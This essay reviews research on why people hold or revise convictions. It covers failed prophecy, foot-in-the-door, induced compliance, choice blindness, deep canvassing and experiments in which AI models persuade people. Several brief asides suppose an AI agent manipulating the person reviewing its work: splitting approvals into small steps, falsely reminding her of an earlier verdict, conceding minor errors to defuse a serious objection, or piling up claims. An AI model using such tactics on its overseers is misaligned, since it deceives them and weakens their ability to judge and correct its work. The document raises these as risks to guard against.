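The researchers also influenced the events they were there to observe. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and believed he had great spiritual importance. When the aliens did not arrive, Riecken ridiculed her first explanation and left the house. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with the doubts he claimed to have. Laughead replied, "I've cut every bridge. I've turned my back on the world." He said he could not let himself doubt. Riecken went back inside and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin then brightened and wrote down the message about the cancelled flood.

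Laughead's reply sounds like a description of commitment. He had lost his job for promoting the prophecy, and he offered this sacrifice as a reason to keep believing. But he was also comforting someone he considered a spiritual leader, who had just begged him for reassurance, so we cannot know what he would have said otherwise.

Kelly also argues that the belief did not last long. The group broke up, and in 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected the aliens to pick her up physically. Her later followers published 24 volumes of her teachings, which contain no defense of the prediction or the message that replaced it. This part of Kelly's case is less conclusive because Martin may have been reinterpreting the prophecy instead of admitting it was wrong, and Kelly found no record that the Laugheads ever formally renounced it. All three continued to believe in messages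 from aliens.

In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas says Kelly might have paid more attention to how the three became more committed to UFO beliefs after the prophecy failed. Gulyas also doubts that the study's flaws damage the idea of cognitive dissonance as much as Kelly suggests. Kelly answers that belief in aliens was common in these circles before Martin's prediction, and that the psychologists had claimed, more specifically, that faith in a failed prophecy survives.

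Martin and the Laugheads seem to have stopped promoting the prediction but kept the wider beliefs that had made it plausible. Nyhan described something similar in politics, where people accept a correction without changing their opinion of the politician.

Studies of other groups give little support to the claim about recruitment. Kelly cites research on Pentecostals, a Baha'i group and Jehovah's Witnesses in which failed predictions did not lead to a burst of recruitment. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that recruitment suffered. *When Prophecy Fails* is therefore poor evidence that contradiction makes people believe more strongly. Even an honest account of one group could not have settled the matter, because nobody knows how similar believers would have behaved if they had sacrificed less.

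### From a small request to a large one

Commitment can also lead people to agree to things they had not planned to. Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance without Pressure*, tested whether people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one. This is called the foot-in-the-door effect.

In the first experiment, researchers phoned women in California and asked a few questions about household soap. Three days later they asked if five or six men could spend two hours going through the house and listing the products in it. About 53% of those who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 22% of those who had received no earlier call. In the second experiment, they asked residents to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving on their front lawn. Of those who had previously accepted a small sign about safe driving, 76% agreed, compared with about 17% of those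 who had received no earlier request.

The second experiment also included people whose first request had nothing to do with driving. Some had signed a petition to keep California beautiful, and almost half later agreed to the large sign. They had not taken a position on road safety, so they could not have been defending one. Freedman and Fraser suggested that agreeing to the first request had changed some attitude, perhaps toward helping in general. According to Isenberg and Brauer, the most popular explanation now is self-perception, the idea that people infer their attitudes partly from their own behaviour. Someone who has just signed a petition may conclude that she is the kind of person who supports good causes.

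Later experiments have mostly found much smaller effects. Beaman, Cole and colleagues (1983) found in *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* that nearly half of the studies they reviewed showed no effect or an effect in the wrong direction. The average effect was positive but weak. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984) also found a small average effect in their meta-analysis. A small request probably does make a large one somewhat easier to accept, but it is unlikely to raise agreement from 17% to 76%.

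These experiments also did not measure whether people's opinions had changed. A resident may accept an ugly sign because refusing feels awkward, and still think that signs do nothing for road safety. Similarly, an AI agent that asks a reviewer to approve ten small steps might get her to approve a result she would have rejected if she had seen it all at once. Each step would have been easy to accept after the last one, so her final approval would not necessarily mean that she thought the result was safe. This is an extrapolation, since Freedman and Fraser studied requests from strangers, not the review of technical work.

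Isenberg and Brauer report that small first requests work better when the person asking tells people they are free to refuse. Joule, Girandola and Bernard, in *How Can People Be Induced to Willingly Change Their Behavior?*, group this technique, known as the foot-in-the-door, with others that get people to agree while feeling they chose freely, and connect them with the theory of commitment. If the theory is right, people should become more attached to what they chose to do than to what someone told them to do. Psychologists have tested this idea most thoroughly by getting people to argue against their own views.

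### Arguing for the other side

Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, had male students spend an hour on deliberately boring tasks, such as turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. They then paid some of the students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Later, an interviewer asked all the students to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from -5 to 5.

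Students who had told no lie rated the tasks -0.45 on average. Those paid $20 to lie gave an average of -0.05, and those paid $1 gave 1.35. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 was enough to justify the lie, while students paid only $1 lacked that excuse and so reduced their discomfort by deciding that the tasks had not been so bad. This design became known as induced compliance. The study had only 20 students in each group, after the researchers discarded the answers of 11 others.

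Later researchers usually varied freedom of choice instead of payment. They asked students to write an essay in favour of something the students opposed, and either stressed that they could refuse or told them to write it. The theory predicts that students who feel free to refuse will change their attitudes more, because they cannot blame the researcher for what they wrote.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran by far the largest test of this prediction, reported in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. They based the test on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, not the 1959 study of payment. They recruited 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries and used the answers of 3,822 in the main analysis. At nearly all the universities, the essay was about raising tuition fees, which students strongly opposed.

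The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three tasks. One group wrote arguments for higher fees after hearing that they were free to refuse. Another group wrote the same kind of arguments because the researcher told them to. The last group was also free to refuse, but wrote about other policies the university should consider. Most students had rated their support for higher fees from 1 to 9 about two weeks earlier, and everyone rated it after writing.

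| Task | Average support afterwards | Average change since the earlier rating |
|---|---|---|
| Argued for higher fees, free to refuse | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued for higher fees, told to do it | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote about other policies, free to refuse | 2.14 | +0.47 |

The comparison between the two groups who argued for higher fees failed, as freedom to refuse made no detectable difference to their attitudes. Students did notice the freedom. Those who could refuse rated their freedom at 6.50 on a 9-point scale, compared with 4.44 for those who were told to write.

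The comparison that held up was between students who argued for higher fees and students who wrote about something else. Those who argued for higher fees ended up about half a point more favourable, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. They still firmly opposed higher fees on average, at 2.6 out of 9. Support also rose by almost half a point among students who never argued for higher fees, so about half of the rise in the groups that did had nothing to do with their arguments.

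The failed comparison is a problem for commitment theory as well as dissonance theory. Students who were free to refuse agreed aloud to write the essay, signed and dated a form, and ticked a box to say whether the university committee could see their arguments. By the usual standards, they had committed themselves more than students who were told to write the essay, yet their attitudes changed no more.

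Defenders of the theory replied that the study had not removed enough of the students' choice. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones pointed out that students who were told to write the essay still rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they too may have felt responsible for it. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, accepted this as a reason for caution. But they found nine earlier studies in which people with little choice had reported even more freedom, and the researchers had still interpreted the results as support for the theory. They also agreed that one failed design cannot refute cognitive dissonance as a whole.

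The older evidence is weak enough that chance and selective publication could explain much of it. Most of the roughly 100 earlier experiments that Sleegers and colleagues list had fewer than 25 people per group. Croyle and Cooper had 10 per group and reported an effect of 2.4 standard deviations. Many researchers also excluded people who refused to write the essay or argued for their own side instead. Vaidis and colleagues point out that these people tend to have the strongest attitudes, so excluding them makes attitudes look easier to change. Their own main analysis included these people, and the pattern was the same without them.

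It is still unclear why arguing for higher fees had any effect. Students who argued for them reported feeling more uncomfortable and conflicted than those who wrote about other policies, as dissonance theory predicts. But those who felt most uncomfortable tended to be less favourable to higher fees afterwards. This could mean that discomfort does not cause the change, or that the firmest opponents disliked writing the essay most and also changed their views least.

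A simpler explanation is self-persuasion. A student who spends five minutes thinking of reasons to raise fees may find one or two she had not considered. Vaidis and colleagues could not rule this out, and it would explain why freedom of choice made no difference, since a person can find a good argument whether or not she volunteered to look for one. It would also make the change more reasonable than dissonance theory implies. The danger is that the student looked for reasons on only one side. A reviewer who must write a justification for accepting an AI's answer could persuade herself in the same way, unless she also writes down the case for rejecting it.

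### Defending an answer one never gave

In all these experiments, people had really done the thing that influenced them. Research on choice blindness tests what happens when they only think they did. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People missed most of the swaps, and many gave reasons for preferring a face they had just turned down.

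The same research group, at Lund University in Sweden, also tested moral and political opinions, because a preference between two strangers' faces is not a conviction. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg gave 160 people a paper survey about moral principles and current controversies. When people turned the page, a hidden patch came away and reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings unchanged, so someone who had agreed with a statement now appeared to have agreed with its opposite. The researchers then asked people to read out some of their answers and explain them. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued clearly for the opposite of the view they had given a few minutes earlier.

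In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) tested the same idea during the 2010 Swedish election campaign. They asked voters about 12 issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, then secretly altered the answers so that the total favoured the side each voter opposed. The voters noticed no more than 22% of the altered answers, and 92% of them accepted the false total as their own. Afterwards, as many as 48% were willing to consider voting for the other coalition, but the researchers did not show that anyone changed their vote.

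People in these studies may have noticed something odd but said nothing, or defended the altered answer to avoid looking foolish. If so, their real opinions should not have changed. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested this by asking people about the same issues again later in the session and a week after it. In the first experiment, 140 people answered political questions, and the researchers reversed some of their answers. One group only had to confirm the answers, and another also had to give reasons for them.

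People corrected about half of the altered answers. In both groups, attitudes had moved toward the false answers, and the change was still there a week later. The change was considerably larger among those who had given reasons. The researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment with 232 people. Politeness toward the researcher is a poor explanation, because the change lasted a week and was larger when people had to argue for the false answer. But people may also have remembered the false answer and tried to repeat it.

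In the second experiment, people with better analytical skills corrected more of the changes, but people who were more involved in politics did not. Caring about a subject may therefore give less protection than checking carefully. Still, people rejected half of the changes, so they cannot be led to accept just any answer as their own.

The basic effect has replicated well with faces, moral questions and political opinions. Rieznik and colleagues (2017) found it in a large study of political statements in Argentina, where people's confidence and level of agreement helped distinguish easily altered answers from stable ones. The evidence for lasting change is thinner, since it comes mainly from the Swedish group and covers only a week.

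People in choice blindness studies had never considered the altered answers, but once they accepted them as their own, they defended them and moved toward them. Commitment seems to make people defend the last act they recognise as their own, whether or not it reflects a considered view. The same could happen if an AI wrongly reminded a reviewer that she had already found the tests adequate, and then asked her to explain why. A reviewer who stands firmly by a verdict may be defending either a careful judgement or a hasty click.

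## How conversations between people change minds

Some campaigners and political scientists think people cling to a conviction partly because of how others challenge it. People who are told they are wrong have a reason to defend themselves, and they have less to defend when they talk with someone who listens, does not judge and describes real experiences. The best-tested method of this kind is called deep canvassing. The study that first made it famous turned out to be worthless, but other studies have found that it can change attitudes for months, though only slightly on average.

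### The LaCour and Green study

In 2014 the journal Science published a study by Michael LaCour, a graduate student, and the political scientist Donald Green. They reported that talking for about 20 minutes with a gay canvasser made voters much warmer toward gay people, and that the change lasted more than a year. The data supposedly came from 11,948 voters in Los Angeles County.

Two other political scientists, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, admired the study and wanted to extend it. When they launched a pilot in May 2015, notably fewer people answered their survey than LaCour and Green had reported. They called the firm they believed had run the original survey to ask how it had got so many people to respond. The firm said it did not know the project and had never employed the person they asked for (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015, *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)*).

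They then looked more closely at the data, in which voters had rated their feelings toward gay people on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. The first ratings were statistically indistinguishable from those in a 2012 national survey, which is very unlikely for volunteers from one county. People answering such questions tend to pick certain numbers, especially 50, and the first ratings clustered in this way but the later ones did not. Each later rating looked like the person's first rating plus a random number. If voters had really changed their minds after the first survey, the change should have carried over from one later survey to the next, but the changes in each survey were unrelated to those in the next. Anyone could have produced nearly the same data by copying the national survey and adding random noise.

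On 19 May, Green asked Science to retract the paper. According to PBS's *Face-to-face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says*, the journal did so on 28 May, and LaCour denied the accusations but said he could not disprove them because the original data no longer existed. He admitted that the $793,000 in research grants he had claimed were not real, according to Bartlett's *The Unraveling of Michael LaCour* (2015).

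The retraction left open whether the method worked, because nobody had properly tested it. Broockman and Kalla went ahead with their own experiment.

### How deep canvassing works

Kalla and Broockman argue in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (2019) that people resist persuasion to protect their self-image. Giving way means admitting a mistake and can make them feel manipulated. Arguments are also easy to answer. A voter who hears that immigrants are a small share of the population can reply that immigrants still compete for jobs, but will find a story about a canvasser's friend harder to answer. This fits Kunda's view that people keep a belief as long as they can justify it.

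In their experiment on attitudes to unauthorized immigrants, a conversation went roughly like this:

1. The canvasser knocked unannounced, asked what the voter thought about a policy on immigrants, and asked what considerations the voter saw on each side.
2. The canvasser told a story about an immigrant they knew, or about themselves if they were an immigrant, and asked about the voter's own experiences with immigrants.
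3. The canvasser asked the voter to describe a time when someone had shown them compassion. If the voter said something hostile about immigrants, the canvasser showed interest and did not criticise it.
4. The canvasser asked questions that encouraged the voter to work out what these stories implied, ideally aloud and in the voter's own words.
5. Only then did the canvasser correct common misconceptions and explain their own support for the policy. They finished by asking whether the conversation had changed the voter's mind, and why.

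Step 4 relies on self-persuasion, which may also explain why students disliked higher tuition fees slightly less after writing essays in favour of them.

### What the door-to-door experiments found

Broockman and Kalla made it hard for voters to guess why their attitudes were being measured. They recruited voters by post for a series of online surveys on many topics, and never mentioned that a canvasser might visit. Canvassers then visited the voters who had answered. They talked briefly about an unrelated topic with a randomly chosen control group, so that the comparison included only people who had opened the door. The later surveys seemed unrelated to the visit.

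In the first experiment, published in 2016, 56 canvassers spoke with 501 voters in the Miami area, either about transgender people or about recycling. The conversations about transgender people raised warmth toward them by about 10 points on the feeling thermometer, and the effect was still there three months later. The effect on policy views was less clear, because support for a law against discrimination did not rise until the third follow-up survey, when the researchers added a definition of "transgender" to the question.

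Kalla and Broockman then ran three larger experiments, in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters in seven places. The table gives the average effect, in standard deviations, on a combined measure of prejudice and support for policies. The average includes everyone who came to the door or phone, even those who soon ended the conversation.

| Topic and method | Effect | Last follow-up |
|---|---|---|
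| Transgender people, at the door (2016) | 0.16 | 3 months |
| Immigrants, stories and arguments | 0.08 | about 4.5 months |
| Immigrants, arguments only | 0.02, possibly zero | about 4.5 months |
| Transgender people, personal stories and a video | 0.08 | 1 month |
| Transgender people, video story only | 0.08 | 1 month |
| Transgender people, personal stories by phone | 0.04 | 1 month |

The experiment on immigrants gives the best evidence that the stories mattered. Canvassers corrected the same misconceptions and made the same arguments in both versions, but the version without stories had no detectable effect. Politeness toward the researchers is also a poor explanation, since both groups could tell what the canvasser wanted. The conversations with stories were longer, averaging 11 minutes compared with 5, but length alone probably does not explain the result, because in the next experiment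 conversations of 10.5 minutes worked no better than those of 7.7 minutes.

The voter's own story seems to matter less than the theory suggests. In the shorter conversations in that experiment, canvassers used a video of a transgender woman describing how a restaurant manager had tried to make her use the men's toilets. They did not tell their own stories or ask for the voter's, and the effect was about the same. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, tested the parts of these conversations separately in three more field studies. Hearing about the experiences of people in the other group was enough to reduce prejudice, and the effect was no weaker when people were not asked to recall a similar experience. The experiments do not show whether the stories would work as well if the canvasser were less patient or more critical.

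An effect of 0.08 standard deviations is small. It would be a shift of 2.4 points on a 100-point scale where answers have a standard deviation of 30. In the immigration experiment, the conversation with stories made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to strongly support legal status for certain immigrants who had arrived as children. That is about one more strong supporter for every 21 people who came to the door.

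It is also unclear how many opponents changed sides. Across all the immigration policies, the share that people strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%, but the share they supported at all rose by only 2.2 points, which could be chance. So some of the change may have come from people who already leaned toward these policies. But the effects lasted through an election campaign in which President Trump repeatedly warned voters about immigrants. In the later experiments on attitudes toward transgender people, the effects also lasted after researchers showed participants an opposing advertisement during the follow-up surveys.

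### Talking to someone from the other party

Deep canvassers have training and a script, unlike the ordinary Democrats and Republicans whose conversations Santoro and Broockman (2022) studied in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*. Affective polarization is dislike of people who support the other party. The researchers paired strangers from opposite parties on video calls. In the first study, they asked all 478 participants to talk about their perfect day, but told only some of them that their partner supported the other party. The study therefore measured the effect of knowing that a partner supports the other party during a pleasant conversation.

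Those who knew felt 9 points warmer toward the other party's voters afterwards, on a 100-point scale. Three months later the effect had disappeared. Even right after the call, they were no closer to the other party's policy views and no less willing to vote for candidates from their own party who violated democratic norms.

In the second study, of 338 people, some pairs discussed what they liked about their own party and others discussed what they disliked about the other party. Neither conversation had a statistically significant effect on warmth, while talking about a perfect day again had a large effect. People who explained what they liked about their own party also felt much less listened to than the control group did. The groups averaged only about 85 people, so the study could have missed a modest effect of the political conversations. Discussing the other party's flaws may have moved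 people's policy views toward that party, but this effect was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

The warmth sometimes lasts longer. *Bridging the divide*, from the European university alliance CIVICA, describes an experiment in which talking with someone from the other party reduced hostility for at least three months. People enjoyed these conversations as much as those with someone from their own party, but learned slightly less from them.

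These experiments mostly show people changing how they feel about their opponents. They are much weaker evidence that people change their convictions, because someone can come to like a supporter of the other party and still disagree with them about everything.

### People who ask for a challenge

People sometimes change their minds through open disagreement, at least when they have invited it. On Change My View, a Reddit forum, users post an opinion, give their reasons and invite others to argue. If a reply changes their view, they give its writer a "delta" and explain what persuaded them. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) studied more than 18,000 of these discussions. Users who post an opinion must accept that they may be wrong, so they are probably easier to persuade than most people.

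Even so, most of them did not award a delta. Successful challengers are rare too. In a set of discussions about social, moral and political issues, 91.3% of users had never received a delta, according to *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026).

When people did change their minds, they usually did so early. In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. Early arrival also helped people who were new to the forum, so the advantage was not just a result of experienced debaters arriving first. Challengers who had a little back-and-forth with the poster were more likely to succeed, but among those who replied five times, only about one in 3,000 did, and none of the 129 who replied six times or more did. Persistence may harden people's resistance, or long arguments may happen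 mostly with people who were never going to give way.

Tan and colleagues also compared similar replies to the same post. Using different words from the original post was the best predictor that a reply would persuade the poster, perhaps because such replies raised something the poster had not considered. Replies that linked to evidence were also more likely to persuade, while those with very intense language were less likely to.

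It was much harder to tell who would concede. Those who did tended to write original posts that were more confident and organised but less intense, though these signs were faint. People shown two posts did no better than chance at guessing which writer would change their mind. A statistical model would rank a writer who conceded above one who did not only 54% of the time.

In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) used AI models to sort replies from the same forum by strategy. Conceding a point or offering a compromise was the strongest predictor of success, followed by showing empathy. Attacking the poster's assumptions and changing the subject both predicted failure. Replies that relied on logic and evidence did slightly worse than others, which seems at odds with Tan and colleagues' finding about links.

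These are correlations, so they do not show that concessions persuade people. A challenger may concede a point because the poster is already being reasonable. Freeborn and colleagues point out that a delta can mean a complete reversal, a small revision or an acknowledgement of a good point. But if concessions do help persuade people, an AI that readily admitted a minor error might more easily talk a reviewer of its work out of a serious objection, even though the minor error would not be evidence of whether the objection was right.

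### Reach, skill and an AI canvasser

Even if these conversations work, it is hard to have many of them. Santoro and Broockman screened 7,756 people for their first study, and only 478 ended up in a conversation. Kalla and Broockman invited 217,600 voters to take part in the immigration experiment, of whom 7,870 answered the first survey and 2,374 were reached by canvassers. Most of the loss came before canvassers reached anyone, and about 70% of those they reached for the full conversation finished it. People who answer surveys and open the door to strangers may also be easier to persuade than those who do neither.

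Good canvassers are also scarce. The groups in the immigration experiment had never done this kind of work and spent about two months preparing. Kalla and Broockman suspect that inexperience is one reason their door-to-door conversations about transgender people were only half as effective as those in the 2016 experiment. An AI could have far more conversations, and in other tests AI has outperformed professional canvassers.

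In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,877 Americans either to discuss transgender rights with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for about six exchanges, or to have no conversation. They told the model to ask about the person's values, affirm them, find common ground, tell simulated personal stories and avoid arguing. It also had each person's answers to a questionnaire about moral values, so that it could appeal to loyalty with one person and fairness with another, but it emphasised fairness most in about nine conversations out of ten.

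Immediately afterwards, those who had talked with the AI were about 4 to 5 points warmer toward transgender people on a 100-point scale. A week later the estimates ranged from 1.6 to 3.8 points, and none was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Most of the increase in people's stated willingness to take actions such as signing a petition had also disappeared.

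The effect may not have vanished. More than half the participants did not return after a week, which left the estimates imprecise. In the researchers' most thorough analysis, the lasting effect on warmth could have been anything from slightly below zero to nearly 5 points, so it may have faded completely or not at all. The effect on agreement with statements supporting transgender rights was about 0.09 standard deviations after a week, almost the same as on the first day, but by then it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

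The immediate effect is uncertain as well. During the first session, 12.2% of those assigned to the AI dropped out, compared with 1.5% of the control group. Under the worst assumptions about who left, the effect on warmth could have been zero. Politeness could also explain part of the effect, since the study tested only one version of the conversation.

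## How conversations with AI change minds

The AI canvasser in that experiment avoided arguing. In most other experiments on AI persuasion, researchers have told the model to argue and varied its instructions to learn which parts of a conversation change people's minds. Their results strongly suggest that people will revise even firm beliefs when they hear evidence that answers their own reasons. But an AI can also make far more claims in ten minutes than a person can, and some of its persuasiveness seems to come from the number of claims.

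### Answering a believer's own reasons

Psychologists have often explained belief in conspiracy theories by the needs it satisfies, such as a desire for certainty or control, which implies that facts should do little to change believers' minds. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) proposes a simpler reason why debunking so often fails. Believers tend to have a lot of information about their theory, some of it wrong, and two people can believe the same theory on different evidence. A general rebuttal may never mention the evidence that convinced a particular person, and few human opponents know enough to answer whatever evidence a believer raises.

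An AI model is less likely than a person to run out of answers. In one study, 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory talked with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which was first given each person's theory, reasons and confidence rating. The three-round conversation took about eight minutes. Confidence fell by 16.8 points more than in a control conversation in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27.4% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Even belief in theories about fraud in the 2020 American presidential election, where party loyalty is at stake, fell by 10.6 points more than in the control group.

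Kunda's theory would predict these changes of mind if the AI left people without an adequate reply. But people might instead have deferred to a machine they thought was neutral, responded to its patience and friendliness, or given up because its answers were so long.

### Removing one feature at a time

Costello and colleagues tested these explanations in *Just the Facts*. In the first of two studies, they had 1,290 believers talk with GPT-4 and changed one feature of the procedure for each group.

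| What the researchers changed | Average fall in confidence, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the usual conversation) | 10.9 |
| Warned people that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Told the AI to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to keep its replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Asked for the first rating before people gave their evidence in detail | 10.3 |
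| Left people's own evidence out of the statement they rated | 13.3 |
| Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change made a detectable difference. Warning people about the AI's aim hardly mattered, so they did not need to think it was neutral for their confidence to fall. They did not need much warmth either. When the researchers told the AI to inform people, it did far less to build rapport, but confidence fell by about as much as usual.

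The version without evidence relied on stories, analogies and feelings. In 91% of these conversations, its first message included a request to think about those affected by the events, such as victims of the 9/11 attacks. Its messages contained less than one specific factual claim per conversation on average, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Of the people who started above the midpoint, 5.7% ended below it, compared with 16.5% after the usual conversation.

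This comparison may exaggerate the importance of facts. The instruction ruled out reasoning and sources as well as facts, so the study cannot show which omission mattered most. Some people may also have taken the request to think of the victims as a reproach and become less willing to listen.

The other comparisons were likely to detect a difference only if it was at least 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the whole effect. Friendliness and apparent neutrality could therefore each add 2 or 3 points without showing up in the results, though the study makes it very unlikely that either accounts for most of the effect.

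In the second study, which used the newer model GPT-5.2, a full conversation lowered average confidence by 14.6 points. Confidence fell by 11.8 points in another group, who read a single message in which the AI answered their reasons and had no chance to reply. Relative to the control group, the single message had about 79% of the effect of the full conversation, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. Among people who started above the midpoint, 16.8% dropped below it after the single message, compared with 23.1% after the full conversation.

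Costello and colleagues also compared individual conversations, using a separate model to rate how much the AI's first message relied on each of 16 strategies, which they grouped into five types. Confidence fell further when the AI relied more on evidence and rebuttals, or on sources and experts. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy made no clear difference. This analysis is weaker than the experiment itself because some theories are easier to refute than others. The AI may offer more evidence against a theory when more exists, and people may also give up such a theory more easily.

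People cited facts and logic much more often than the AI's expertise or trustworthiness when the researchers asked what had persuaded them. But people in the experiments by Jordan and colleagues often didn't notice that their answers had changed, so people may not know why their answers changed either.

### Facts in political arguments

Political positions depend on values as well as facts, so evidence might move them less. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. The study measured opinions on a 0 to 100 scale before and after each conversation.

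In each conversation, the model followed one of eight instructions. The instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with no persuasive conversation. The instruction to focus on facts and evidence had the largest effect, 10.6 points. Instructions to appeal to people's moral values or to imitate deep canvassing had smaller effects than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

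Hackenburg and colleagues showed that AI models are better at presenting facts than at imitating a canvasser, not that facts always persuade better than stories. Their finding is therefore compatible with Kalla and Broockman's immigration experiment, in which arguments had a detectable effect only when canvassers also exchanged stories with voters. Those canvassers had real experiences to describe, and they were trying to reduce prejudice against a group of people as well as change opinions on policy.

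The number of facts also seemed to matter. The researchers counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation and compared the averages for the eight instructions. Each additional claim was associated with an effect about 0.3 points larger. A version of GPT-4o released in March 2025 made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 under the other instructions.

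Other ways of making the AI more persuasive had varied results:

- **Personal information.** Giving the model details such as a person's initial opinion, reasons, age or party added only about 0.4 points. This does not show that relevance is unimportant, because people could still raise their own concerns during the conversation.
- **Larger models.** A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model went with a rise of about 1.6 points.
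- **Training for persuasion.** The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's opinion most, and then sent that reply. With openly available models, this added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3. It also increased the number of claims.

Developers use a related method when they train models on reviewers' ratings. If reviewers more readily approve answers that make many claims, the training could encourage long lists of claims whether or not the answers improve. The persuasion experiments did not test this, because participants gave their opinions on politics rather than judging an AI's work.

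Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining the most effective methods could move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. These figures measure shifts in stated positions immediately after a conversation, and much of the change fades within months.

The same emphasis on facts worked in election campaigns. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned voters to talk with an AI that supported one of two leading candidates, then asked which candidate they preferred on a 0 to 100 scale. The two groups ended up 2.9 points apart in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. These gaps combine the effects of both AIs, so they are not directly comparable with the effect of one conversation measured against a control.

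When the researchers told the AI not to use facts, the gap shrank by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland. In Poland, tailoring the AI's arguments to the voter made little difference to their effect.

*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that in the United States, the AI supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her, while the AI supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. Even these shifts are large by campaign standards. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. It also notes that voters outside an experiment can ignore a chatbot and will hear from many other sources.

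The American effect may have been smaller because most voters already knew a lot about Trump and Harris. The AI had far more influence when Lin and colleagues asked people in Massachusetts about legalising psychedelic drugs, a much less familiar question. Among the 193 people without extreme views, those who heard the case for legalisation ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those who heard the case against. This is consistent with people responding to evidence they have not heard before. But voters also care more about who becomes president than about a local ballot measure, so loyalty could explain some of the difference.

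### A contest with skilled persuaders

If facts are persuasive, a well-prepared person should be able to use them too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the three experiments on political attitudes, people in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with one of 10 policy positions, exchanged written messages with a person or an AI arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

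The models, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, all had instructions to emphasise information. The researchers gave the stronger human persuaders time to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Experience or preparation | Effect compared with a control conversation, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None required | 4.7 | 8.2 |
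| 87 tournament winners | About the top tenth of those in a four-round persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Another eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

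The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. During the coaching they could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made more claims, but their improvement of about one point could have been chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

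Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. Some people near the midpoint would probably have changed sides anyway, so the difference between AI and human persuaders, about 16 percentage points, is more informative than the 48%.

The AI lost its lead when the researchers made it match the length and speed of human replies. Its usual replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The constrained version sent replies of 55 words after an average delay of 92 seconds. This reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points. The estimated difference between it and the coached debaters was then zero, with a plausible range of less than two points in either direction.

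The constrained AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. People rated both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell only about half as much. So the AI seems to have beaten the debaters mainly because it could give people more information per conversation.

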